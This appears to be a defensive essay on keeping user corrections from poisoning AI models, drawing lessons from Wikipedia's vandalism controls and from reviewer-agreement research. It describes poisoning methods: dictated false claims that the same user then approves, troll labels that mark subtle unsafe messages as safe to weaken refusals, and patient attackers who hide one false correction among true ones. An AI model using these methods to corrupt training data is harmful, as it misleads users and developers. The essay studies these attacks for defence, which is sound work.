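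Even a perfect limit wouldn't stop people from selling or lending their credentials. Porcelli's system can't distinguish a rented token from one the owner has given to their own AI assistant. And a real person may be responsible for a correction that a program wrote.

This problem ruined Idena, a cryptocurrency project launched in 2019 that made participants prove they were human by taking tests at the same time. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how hidden pools of accounts soon formed. The accounts belonged to real people, but "puppeteers" controlled most of the pools and, at best, paid the members to keep passing the tests. Three entities came to control about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards, the paper reports. So even a developer who knows that fifty corrections came from fifty people can't assume that those people decided independently.

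Credentials may also exclude people or discourage them from speaking. Adler and colleagues note that around 850 million people have no official identity document, and that a hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents. Some people might stay silent because they fear exposure, even if the system does protect them. Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* calls the technology "constitutional infrastructure" because it will help determine who can act and speak online.

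An AI company also loses information when people who can't prove who they are don't submit corrections. A refugee without papers may know better than most users that a chatbot is wrong about asylum procedures. Who sent a correction doesn't matter once a reviewer has confirmed it, so the company can avoid much of this harm by letting anyone submit a correction for investigation and asking for a credential only when it would give the correction extra weight without checking it.

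### Judging a user's whole record

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested whether a developer should judge messages one at a time or look at everything a user has submitted. They used labels from simulated users to train a small model to recognise unsafe messages. Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user. In the main test, half the users were honest and half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

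To find bad labels, the team trained a model on part of the data and had it predict the labels for the rest. One filter removed every label that disagreed with the prediction. Another removed all of a user's labels if too many of them disagreed. A third combined the two by removing the worst users completely and then dropping individual suspicious labels from everyone else. The table shows how often the final model was wrong:

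| Filter | All users honest | Half are trolls who usually give wrong labels | Half are trolls who call subtle unsafe messages safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Single messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Whole users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both combined | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the bad labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing whole users worked worse than judging single messages, partly because it threw away the trolls' correct labels. Combining the two methods worked best, since a doubtful label looks more suspicious when the same user has submitted several other doubtful ones. The team found a similar advantage in 527 messages from the public release of Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, where the task was to find bad messages rather than false labels.

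The last column is the most worrying for anyone concerned about a model's values. It shows the results for "gaslight" trolls, who submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and marked them all as safe. None of the methods improved on ordinary training, and the filters in the table made the results worse. This may be partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of these difficult messages to counter the trolls' labels. Someone who wanted to weaken a chatbot's refusals would probably also choose borderline cases.

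These filters are also poorly suited to corrections because they distrust users who disagree with a model, and anyone who corrects a model disagrees with it. An expert who reports only subtle errors could look just like a troll. It would be safer to judge users by how often their earlier corrections passed a check against sources or tests.

The Chatbot Arena studies later applied the same idea to voting histories, with a formal statistical test of whether an account's votes fit normal behaviour. Their results suggest that a whole record helps against careless attackers but not against patient ones, who can mix in enough normal activity to pass. A patient attacker could likewise submit twenty true corrections about dates and then one false one about a drug. The kettle company that reports only unfavourable errors would have a perfect record, because everything it submits is true. (A later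 section covers how to turn a record into a weight.)

### Approving a sentence the user dictated

Suppose a user tells a chatbot to flip a coin and say that a wag is an animal from the African jungle if it lands heads, or that no such species exists if it lands tails. The chatbot says that the wag is an animal, and the user clicks thumbs-up. Hillel and colleagues used this method in their feedback poisoning experiments. The user supplied both the claim and the approval, but in the training data it looks as if the model made the claim and a person confirmed it.

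A thumbs-up is evidence that a claim is true only if users are more likely to give one when it is true than when it is false. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{thumbs-up} \mid \text{claim is true})}{P(\text{thumbs-up} \mid \text{claim is false})}$$

If ordinary users approve 30% of true answers and 10% of false ones, a thumbs-up triples the odds that the answer is true. The user who invented the wag had decided to approve the sentence before the chatbot produced it. They would have clicked thumbs-up whether or not wags existed, so their approval doesn't change the odds.

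People often dictate content for good reasons, for example when they ask a chatbot to translate a letter or put a list into a table, and their approval still shows that it did the job well. But as Hillel and colleagues point out, preference tuning reinforces the whole reply, including any false claim in it. They also found that the attack on multiple-choice answers worked better when the attacker ended the instructions with an ordinary question, such as "What is a Wag?" The model then learned to connect the false answer with a question that other people might ask.

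A developer can look for replies that repeat claims from the user's earlier messages, then leave those replies out of training on facts or check the claims separately. Simple repetition is easy to find, but the source of a claim is harder to trace if the user hints at the answer or puts it in an uploaded document or a saved memory. The developer therefore needs the whole conversation and anything else in the model's input, not just the last reply and the click.

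The same reasoning applies to honest corrections. When a user says that Amundsen reached the South Pole in 1911, the chatbot agrees, and the user clicks thumbs-up, the click adds no evidence about the date. The developer has one person's claim and should count it once. A thumbs-up is more useful when the chatbot has revised an answer after a complaint about tone, because the user is the best judge of whether the new version is what they wanted.

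### From the user's message to a model version

A correction can change after the user sends it. If someone writes "December 1911, not 1912", a program that extracts corrections might save 1912 as the right answer. A reviewer might misunderstand the complaint, or a privacy filter might remove a name that the correction depended on. To catch such errors, the developer should keep the original message alongside each later version and record who or what made each change. Digital signatures can reveal whether a record was altered after signing, but not whether the signed answer was right.

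Provenance is harder to establish when the data comes from outside the company. Koh and colleagues note that developers may struggle to verify the origin and integrity of reference answers in datasets that outsiders contribute to or maintain. A correction that has passed through several public collections may come with no record of its author or the original conversation, leaving most of the five questions unanswered.

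The record should also link each correction to the model version that gave the disputed answer and to every version trained on the correction. The first link shows whether the correction is out of date. If the developer later discovers that fifty accounts submitting corrections belonged to one person, the second link shows which versions to test for damage.

Deleting the fifty corrections from the database would not repair those versions. In simplified form, one step of training is

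$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

where θ stands for the numbers inside the model, η is the size of the step, and wᵢ is the weight of record *i*. The term ∇ℓᵢ describes how changing those numbers would change the model's loss on that record. After the step, the model works from the new numbers and no longer needs the record. The developer can't simply subtract one correction's contribution later either, because every subsequent step started from numbers that the correction had already altered.

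The error can also spread to versions that never trained on the fake corrections. If the developer uses an affected model to write or judge training examples for its successor, the successor may learn the same false claim. The developer therefore needs to record which models helped produce each training set.

Systems that learn by writing instructions for themselves have a similar problem. Koh and colleagues cite research in which an AI agent derived instructions from poisoned experiences, and those instructions still worked after the original records were gone. Here, a developer can at least find the harmful instruction and delete it.

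Keeping these links may conflict with promises to separate feedback from users' identities. A developer could replace each identity with a random code that shows which corrections share an author but not who the author is. Anonymity would still be imperfect because people sometimes reveal themselves in what they write. If a user asks for deletion, the developer could erase the text and keep only the code and the list of affected versions, which is enough to know what to retest.

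## Review and reversal: lessons from Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps a history like this for every article, storing each version with the account or network address behind it. Almost anyone can edit most of its pages. An edit resembles a user correction in which the user writes the reference answer, except that it usually takes effect at once. Wikipedia's volunteers have spent more than two decades separating useful edits from vandalism (deliberate damage to a page), and their experience is probably the best evidence on how to review corrections from strangers.

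### Following one bad edit

Suppose someone without an account adds the line "AMUNDSEN CHEATED" to Wikipedia's article on Roald Amundsen. Before saving the edit, the software checks it against edit filters, which are rules that experienced volunteers write. *You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020) describes filter 50, "Shouting", which triggers when a new or unregistered user adds a line of more than 12 characters in capitals to an article. The user sees a warning that the edit looks unconstructive, and can revise it, save it anyway or report that the filter is wrong.

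Other filters log an edit, tag it for volunteers to look at, limit how often someone can repeat an action, or refuse to save the edit. The guidelines reserve refusal for severe cases and those where the community has agreed on it. A new filter at first only logs its matches, so its managers can see what it would catch before it affects anyone. Of the 201 filters active on English Wikipedia in January 2019, Vaseva and Müller-Birn counted 134 that targeted vandalism and 55 that targeted honest mistakes, such as adding a claim without a source. The managers hid nearly half of the active filters from the public, mainly because a determined vandal could read a rule and evade it.

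The vandal tries again in lower case, and this time the edit goes live. Within seconds, a program called ClueBot NG scores it. The German technology project reframetech compares the bot to an email spam filter. It learns from edits that people have labelled as vandalism or as acceptable, and it also takes into account the user's past contributions. If the score is above a threshold, the bot reverts the edit by restoring the previous version and warns the user.

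Next, the vandal changes 1911 to 1912. A new digit looks harmless, so the filters and the bot may both miss it. But some volunteers patrol a list of recent changes, and others keep watchlists of articles they care about. The software shows them the old and new text side by side, so they can spot the new date, check the source and revert the edit. Some patrollers use tools that queue suspicious edits. One of these tools has a leaderboard, and Vaseva and Müller-Birn mention that some volunteers worry it tempts people to pick easy cases. A company that paid its reviewers for each correction they handled would create the same temptation, and reviewers would be most likely to neglect subtle errors like a wrong date.

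If the vandal keeps going, volunteers typically send up to four increasingly stern warnings. An administrator, a volunteer with extra powers, can then block the account for a few hours or indefinitely. If the vandal returns under new names (Wikipedia's version of a Sybil attack), a few trusted users can use a tool called CheckUser to look up the network addresses behind the accounts. It helped them uncover 381 accounts involved in writing promotional articles and extorting money from the articles' subjects. CheckUser can also expose innocent people, so the software logs every use and a separate commission audits those uses.

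Sometimes the vandals really are different people. In 2006, the comedian Stephen Colbert suggested that his viewers vandalise the article on elephants, and administrators protected many elephant-related pages. They can choose between several settings:

| Setting | Who can change what readers see |
|---|---|
| Semi-protection | Accounts at least 4 days old with at least 10 edits |
| Extended confirmed protection | Accounts at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits |
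| Full protection | Administrators only |
| Pending changes | Anyone can edit, but readers don't see a newcomer's edit until a reviewer accepts it |

A developer could borrow the idea of protecting one subject at a time. During a campaign about a drug, it could stop giving extra weight to new accounts' corrections about that drug. New accounts' corrections on other subjects would keep their extra weight, so a specialist who had just joined could still contribute there.

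### What the bot's error rate means for 10,000 edits

ClueBot NG, a bot that reverts vandalism on Wikipedia, catches more of it when its operators let it wrongly revert more good edits. In *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a public Wikipedia discussion, the bot's false-positive rate was 0.25%, meaning it would wrongly revert about one good edit in 400. A rough estimate from 2015 is that bots removed about half of all vandalism.

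Suppose 500 of 10,000 edits are vandalism. At these rates, the bot reverts 250 of them and leaves 250 for people to find. It also reverts about 24 of the 9,500 good edits, so roughly 9% of its reverts are mistakes. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would save about 14 of those edits but let more vandalism through.

The proportion of mistakes depends heavily on how common vandalism is. If *v* is the share of edits that are vandalism, *d* the share of vandalism that the bot catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of reverts that are mistakes is

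$$\frac{(1-v)\,f}{(1-v)\,f + v\,d}$$

If 100 of 10,000 edits are bad, instead of 500, a third of the reverts are mistakes. If only 10 of 10,000 user corrections were fake, an equally accurate filter would remove 5 fakes and 25 honest corrections. Most users who correct a model are probably sincere, so a developer should expect such a filter to remove mostly honest corrections.

The developer can reduce the harm by sending suspicious corrections to a reviewer instead of deleting them. Wikipedia also uses scores to choose edits for human review. Wikimedia's *More better model information and threshold optimizations* gives a sample setting for ORES, a service that has scored edits since 2015. At that setting, people would find 90.8% of damaging edits by checking the riskiest 25.7% of all edits. If 500 of 10,000 edits were damaging, they would check 2,570 edits and find 454 of the damaging ones.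 The other 2,116 would be fine, and the people who made them would have lost nothing. The figures are old, but they show why a threshold for human review can be much lower than one for automatic removal.

### Review before publication and review after it

Wikipedia mostly reviews changes after publication, so a change takes effect immediately and reviewers undo it later if it is bad. Pending changes and the strictest edit filters are examples of review before publication, in which a change has no effect until someone approves it.

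Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used outages of ClueBot NG to test how well later review works. The bot stopped running four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. During the outages, edits that needed reverting stayed up almost twice as long. Volunteers and other tools eventually reverted them, which suggests that the layers of review overlap enough for one to fail without lasting damage.

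However, a study of reverts can't count bad edits that nobody found, and some bad edits last a long time. In May 2005, someone added false and defamatory claims to the biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler, and they stayed there for about four months. Copies of the article on other websites remained online for another three weeks after Wikipedia replaced its version.

Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied a system called FlaggedRevs, which holds back edits from people who are new or have no account until a trusted volunteer approves them. On German Wikipedia, registered editors become trusted automatically after 300 edits, if they have explained at least 30 of them. The team compared the year before each of 17 language editions adopted the system with the year after. The table shows the immediate change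 in standard deviations, a measure of how much each figure normally varies within an edition:

| Who made the edits | Bad edits that readers could see | Share of edits that someone reverted | Number of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without accounts | −1.78 | −0.08 | −0.63 |
| People making their first edits with an account | −1.76 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| Returning account holders | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
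| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.33 | −0.32 |

The large drops in the first column of figures are statistically significant but unsurprising, since the system exists to hide such edits. None of the changes in the share of reverted edits was statistically significant, so there is little sign that people edited more carefully because someone would check their work. People without accounts may have edited less, but the evidence for this is weaker. The study could reliably detect only immediate changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed smaller effects.

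Review before publication needs many reviewers. German Wikipedia had almost 20,000 people with reviewing rights, and half of the edits by people without accounts got a decision within two hours. Russian Wikipedia had about 2,400, and the median wait was more than 13 days. In 2017, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, stopped new editions from adopting the system because of technical problems and staffing costs.

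Some contributions may not be worth the effort of reviewing. Wikipedia once tested a tool that asked readers for feedback on articles, but according to Vaseva and Müller-Birn, most of the responses weren't particularly helpful and Wikipedia dropped it. Reader comments are more like the feedback that AI companies collect than edits are, so people reviewing that feedback could also spend much of their time on unhelpful comments.

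Even so, the case for review before a change takes effect is stronger for AI models than for Wikipedia. Wikipedia editors like to see their work appear, and a long wait may put them off. Someone who corrects a chatbot usually gets a better answer in the same conversation, and won't notice whether the company trains on the correction tomorrow or next month, so the developer loses less goodwill by waiting. A mistake also does more harm in a model because it is harder to undo.

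### The cost to honest newcomers

In 2013, Halfaker et al. argued that Wikipedia's defences had "crippled the very growth they were designed to manage". According to governancexborders' *Algorithmic bureaucracy as an explanation for Wikipedia's editor decline* (2013), the share of newcomers who were trying to help and made useful edits had not changed since 2006, but more of them had their work reverted in their first session. Volunteers had built bots and other tools to make rejecting an edit as easy as possible. Newcomers, who didn't yet know the rules, were affected most and became less likely to stay. Halfaker et al. also found that Wikipedia's written rules had become harder to change, especially for newer editors.

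reframetech describes one such newcomer, who made no edits in the days after ClueBot NG wrongly deleted a contribution. In the 2010 discussion of the bot, a user said it was discouraging to feel like "prey to a machine" and then face an arduous appeal. People who give up at that point don't report the bot's mistake, so its operators will underestimate how many it makes.

Tran and colleagues' results are partly reassuring. Among almost two million newcomers, FlaggedRevs slightly reduced the chance of returning within 60 days. For registered newcomers whose first edits never appeared, the return rate fell by about 2% from a baseline of 67%. This doesn't contradict Halfaker et al., because FlaggedRevs makes newcomers wait for a decision but doesn't necessarily make rejection more likely. Newcomers whose first edits survived were much more likely to return, although people who make better edits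 might already be keener.

Wikipedia has since tried to treat newcomers better. Volunteers changed the public name of the "abuse filter" to "edit filter" so that people who made honest mistakes wouldn't feel accused of abuse. Many filters for such mistakes now explain how to fix the edit. Aaron Halfaker later started ORES, which can direct volunteers to the edits that most need a human decision. In 2025, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested using AI to give people tailored feedback when reviewers reject their drafts. It is unclear how much these changes have done to keep newcomers.

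AI companies can avoid some of this harm because they rarely tell users what happened to a correction. Users who never learn of a rejection aren't discouraged by it, but honest users also get no chance to point out that the reviewer was wrong. A short explanation and an easy way to object would help most when a company takes a visible step, such as disabling someone's feedback button.

### When the reviewers are the problem

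All of these defences assume that the people in charge want accurate articles. These defences failed on Croatian Wikipedia. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reports that a small group of administrators controlled the site from at least 2011 to 2020 and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. When other editors objected, the group reverted their changes and blocked or banned them.

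Between 2017 and 2020, Croatian Wikipedia described Jasenovac as a "collection and labor camp". Croatia's fascist regime murdered prisoners there during the Second World War, and the English, German, French and Spanish editions all called it a concentration and extermination camp. Smallbones (2021) reports in *Croatian Wikipedia* that the administrators, led by a user called Kubura, used fake accounts. One member of the group gained CheckUser access and fabricated data to try to clear another. Kubura was banned from all Wikimedia projects in November 2020.

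On Croatian Wikipedia, the tools for reverting edits, blocking users and tracing fake accounts all worked, but the wrong people controlled them. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed members of the Croatian and Serbian communities to find out why Serbian Wikipedia seemed to have escaped the same problem. They suggest that Croatian Wikipedia was more vulnerable because it was a valuable target, was slow to let new people into positions of authority, and relied more on personal relationships than on formal rules. The explanation is plausible, but interviews about two sites can't rule out others.

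Community Data Science's *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture* calls the Croatian case an outlier that is now largely fixed. The contrast with Serbian Wikipedia has since become less clear. In March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six of Serbian Wikipedia's administrators and most active editors, according to *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026). The foundation gave no public explanation, and an experienced editor said that the six did not seem to be working together, so the bans don't prove that anyone had captured the site. But Serbian Wikipedia has just 10 active administrators for more than 704,000 articles, so a few people can have a lot of influence. English Wikipedia is much better staffed, though its number of active administrators fell to a record low of 411 in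 April 2026.

An AI company's reviewers could also favour one side, because of their own views or their employer's instructions, and outsiders would find it harder to tell. Critics of Croatian Wikipedia could collect evidence from public page histories and take it to the wider Wikimedia community, but still needed years to get results. Someone whose corrections a company keeps rejecting usually can't see the decisions. The company could have a separate team recheck a sample of rejected corrections, since a biased reviewer can do as much damage by rejecting true corrections as by accepting false ones.

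### Text that costs nothing to write

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia banned the use of large language models to write or rewrite articles, because the results often break its content rules. Bluerasberry and colleagues describe two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic improvements to their own writing if they check the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance.

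The ban is partly a response to the burden on reviewers. A chatbot can produce an article with convincing but non-existent references in seconds, while a volunteer may need a long time to discover the problem. Wikipedia now has edit filters that look for signs of AI-written text and citations. In September 2026, it also began to warn editors when they paste text that contains hidden data from a chatbot. These measures catch careless users, but editors can avoid the paste warning by retyping the text or removing the hidden data.

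Fake corrections to an AI model can be just as easy to produce. An attacker can ask a chatbot for a hundred well-argued complaints in different styles, so a detailed correction is no longer good evidence of much effort. Banning chatbot-written corrections outright would be a mistake, because a user who speaks little English might describe a real error with a chatbot's help, much as Wikipedia's exceptions allow. It makes more sense for the developer to check what a correction claims and ignore how polished it is.

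### How a weight update differs from an edit

A Wikipedia edit is public, attributable and exactly reversible. Anyone can see what changed and which account or address made the change, and restoring the old version brings back the old text word for word. An update to a model's weights has none of these properties by default:

| Property | Wikipedia edit | Update to a model's weights | Nearest substitute |
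|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone can compare two versions of a page | Billions of numbers change slightly, usually in private | Comparing old and new answers to fixed questions |
| Attributable | The page history names an account or address | Many people's corrections alter the same numbers | Records linking corrections to model versions |
| Reversible | A volunteer can restore the old text | Nobody can remove one correction separately | Returning to a saved copy |

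The difference in visibility matters most for review after the fact. Volunteers could make up for ClueBot NG's outages because every reader could see the bad edits. If a model learns that Amundsen arrived in 1912, the error appears only in private conversations with people who ask about him. Even if one of them complains, a reviewer can't tell from one answer whether the error came from training or chance.

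#### Delayed adoption

The simplest substitute is to wait before training on corrections. A developer that holds them for two weeks may find out that fifty accounts belong to one person, or that other users disagree with a correction. A company that retrains every five hours, as Cursor can, has much less time to notice such problems.

Delay helps only if someone uses the time to look for problems. The false claims about Seigenthaler stayed up for months on a public page, and hardly anyone browses a company's queue of corrections. Waiting also postpones good corrections, but the developer can check an urgent one and put it in the system prompt in the meantime.

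#### Fixed evaluations

In a fixed evaluation, the developer puts the same questions to the old and new models and compares the answers, much as a Wikipedia volunteer compares two versions of a page. For the Amundsen correction, the questions might cover his arrival date, Scott's arrival date and other expeditions. They might also cover subjects that nobody has corrected, because training can change behaviour that no user mentioned.

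The developer must keep users' feedback out of the reference answers, or a falsehood can pass the test, as it did in Koh and colleagues' experiments. The developer should also keep some questions secret, for the same reason Wikipedia hides some of its filters. But an evaluation covers only what its designers thought to test, which is why a general knowledge test missed Hillel and colleagues' attack.

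The developer can also copy Wikipedia's log-only trials by running the new model on past questions without showing anyone the answers. This puts no users at risk, but it can't reveal how people would react.

#### Small test releases

In a test release, a small share of users gets the new version first. If a fault comes up and somebody reports it in a fraction *r* of conversations, the chance of at least one report in *n* conversations is

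$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If a planted falsehood comes up in one conversation in 10,000, and one user in ten notices and reports it, then *r* is one in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of producing a report, and the developer would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance. Test releases are therefore much better at finding common problems than errors on obscure subjects. They can also miss common problems that users enjoy, such as flattery.

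#### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the numbers in a model at one point in training. Rollback means putting an earlier checkpoint back into service, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

The developer can avoid losing every good correction made since then by training on corrections in batches and saving a checkpoint after each one. Suppose a fault appears somewhere in 64 batches, which is about two weeks of training at one batch every five hours. The developer tests the checkpoint after batch 32 to find out which half introduced the fault, then tests the middle of that half, and so on. This identifies the batch in six tests, as long as the fault persists once it appears. If it was batch 20, the developer can return to the checkpoint after batch 19, leave out the bad corrections and repeat the rest of the training.

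This is closer to a true reversal, but it isn't as clean as reverting a Wikipedia edit. The developer has to pay to repeat the training on 44 later batches. Some of the corrections in those batches responded to the faulty model's answers and may make no sense for the repaired model. If the fault built up gradually over many batches, there may be no single batch to remove.

Developers also have to keep checkpoints for as long as a fault can stay hidden. If a false claim went unnoticed for four months, as the one about Seigenthaler did, a developer who deleted checkpoints after 30 days would have none from before the error to restore.

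## What agreement between reviewers shows

Developers can't keep every checkpoint forever, so it is better to catch a bad correction before training on it. A common method is to show each correction to several reviewers and accept it if they agree. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they were unlikely to agree by chance and if each judged the correction independently.

### Agreement, chance and truth

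Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 corrections. Each accepts 80, and they reach the same verdict on 74. That is only about six more than chance would produce. If each had accepted 80 at random without reading them, they would both have accepted about 64 and both rejected about 4, for a total of about 68 agreements.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

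$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.74 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.19$$

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. These two reviewers had a kappa of only 0.19. It was low because each reviewer rejected 20 corrections, but they agreed on only 7 of those. If each had accepted 50 corrections instead of 80, the same 74% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.48.

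Reviewers of user corrections will probably accept most of what they see, because most users are sincere. Raw agreement will then be high even if the reviewers can't agree on which corrections are bad.

A high kappa doesn't show that the reviewers are right, either. If two reviewers believe that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, they will accept every correction that repeats the myth and reject every one that denies it, so their kappa on that subject will be 1. One reviewer who looks up the date of Amundsen's arrival in a good reference book is more reliable than ten who answer from memory.

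### How often paid annotators agree

Most of the evidence comes from paid annotators comparing a model's answers, which differs slightly from reviewing corrections. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers who chose the best of four answers agreed about 60% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid labellers who compared two summaries agreed 72% of the time.

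OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), those who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic reported that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

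| Who made the judgements | Choice | Raw agreement | Rough kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (2019) | Best of four answers | 60% | 0.47 |
| Summary labellers (2020) | Better of two | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT contractors (2022) | Better of two | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers (2022) | Better of two | 63% | 0.26 |

The kappas in the table assume that nobody declared a tie and that people chose each option equally often, so chance agreement is 25% for four options and 50% for two. Under these assumptions, the researchers' 60% agreement with four options is slightly better than the contractors' 72.6% with two, because agreement by luck is less likely with four.

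Anthropic's low figure partly reflects how it chose its workers. It checked how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, but didn't filter them by the quality of their choices. It hoped that a large and diverse set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. Early in the project, though, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic also didn't expect its workers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. If several of them had approved an answer, their agreement would have been poor evidence that its links were real.

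Newer studies haven't found much better agreement between annotators. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers judged 900 answers from AI assistants. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was 0.32, on a scale like kappa's. Agreement between OpenAI's o3 model and the workers' average was 0.58. The researchers read some of the cases where o3 and the workers disagreed and tended to side with o3, perhaps because the workers lacked time or knowledge of the subject.

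People don't always judge similar things the same way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. In PRISM, a public collection of preferences, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. In another collection, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since similar prompts can deserve different scores. But if a reviewer's verdict would change the next day, we can't expect a second reviewer to match it.

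### Why reviewers disagree

Reviewers may disagree because somebody was careless, because the instructions were unclear, or because they want different things from a model. These causes need different remedies, and a developer can often tell them apart with small experiments.

Carelessness shows up when a reviewer judges the same correction differently some weeks apart. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue among the causes of varying judgements, and suggests calibration tasks and regular audits for annotators whose standards drift. Adding reviewers also helps, because careless errors partly cancel out. In the 2020 summary project, taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

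If the instructions are at fault, agreement should rise when the developer improves them. *Safe RLHF* (2023) tested a simple version of this. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall verdict on two answers. Agreement rose to 69% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. With a single question, each annotator had to decide how much helpfulness was worth a given risk. Someone who reviews a correction faces the same problem if the only options are "accept" and "reject", because a correction can be true but rude, or well meant but irrelevant to other users.

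Differences of value and taste remain after people have read carefully and understood the question. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, the team recovered the individual judgements behind two collections of preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it. Kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The team then read samples of the disagreements to find the causes. One disagreement could have several:

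| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request from the user | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Factual or other errors in the answers played a part in at most a quarter of the disagreements. Most of the others had no right answer, so more careful annotation would not have resolved them. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the examples with the most disagreement, which makes a dataset look more consistent but hides that its annotators wanted different things.

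A majority vote has a similar effect. If three reviewers prefer a short answer and two prefer a long one, the vote produces the same label as a unanimous verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models predicted roughly as strong a preference when annotators had split as when they had agreed, even when the training data included every individual judgement. They got better results with a reward model that predicts a spread of scores instead of a single number. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some social groups. If reviewers from one group tend to be outvoted, the trained model may hardly reflect their views.

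Experts don't necessarily solve this problem. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental health experts disagreed about AI answers because they followed different clinical philosophies. Averaging the scores of a cautious clinician and a more permissive one may produce a score that matches neither approach.

Discussion can greatly increase agreement between reviewers. In the 2020 summary project, researchers agreed 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the comparison, but about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed. Discussion may have cleared up misunderstandings, or more confident researchers may have persuaded the others. Either way, their verdicts were no longer independent evidence. A developer can get independent verdicts and still clear up misunderstandings by recording each reviewer's verdict before they discuss the case.

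### Three reviewers who make the same mistake

Say that each of three reviewers wrongly accepts 10% of fake corrections. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept a given fake with a probability of

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

If three reviewers each miss 10% of fake corrections and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same fake 0.1% of the time, or 10 times in every 10,000. But if all three rely on the same cue, such as whether the correction cites a source, and none of them opens the link, a fake that fools one reviewer will fool them all. Up to 10% of fakes then get through, or 1,000 in every 10,000.

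Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. If they rely on a shared cue for a fraction *s* of corrections and judge the rest independently, with the same 10% error rate in both cases, the chance that all three accept a fake is

$$0.1\,s + 0.001\,(1-s)$$

At *s* = 0.2, when reviewers share a cue one time in five, 2.1% of fakes get through, about 21 times as many as if the reviewers were fully independent.

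Unanimous acceptance is stronger evidence that a correction is true when reviewers judge independently. If each reviewer accepts 90% of true corrections and 10% of false ones, three independent acceptances multiply the odds that a correction is true by 729. If the reviewers always rely on the same cue and so reach the same verdict, three acceptances multiply the odds by only 9, the same as one acceptance.

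#### Annotators who secretly use AI

An annotator paid by the task can paste a correction into a chatbot and submit its verdict. If many annotators do this, the developer pays for several human judgments but gets repeated output from the same model. The usual checks may not reveal this. *HumanAgencyBench* used attention checks, which catch people who don't read the question, but a chatbot could pass them. o3 also agreed with the workers' average score more closely than individual workers did, so an annotator who copied its answers would have looked unusually reliable.

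Secret use also makes the check circular if the chatbot is the model under review or a closely related one. A user corrects the model, the annotator asks the same model whether the user is right, and the model repeats its mistake. The developer would do better to allow AI help openly, record which model each annotator used, and keep some reviewers who work without AI.

#### AI reviewers with the same base model

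This problem arises with AI reviewers even when nobody hides anything. A developer might use three copies of a model and tell them to act as a historian, a sceptic and a fact-checker. The copies have different instructions but learned from the same text, so they are likely to share gaps in their knowledge. If the base model has learned a false date for an obscure expedition, all three may reject the correct one.

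Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models are less accurate at judging errors they can't fix themselves, so a group of similar models is probably weakest where the developer most needs users' help. Asking one model the same question many times reduces random variation in its answers but can't supply a fact the model never learned. Models from different companies should be more independent, though they may have trained on much of the same web text.

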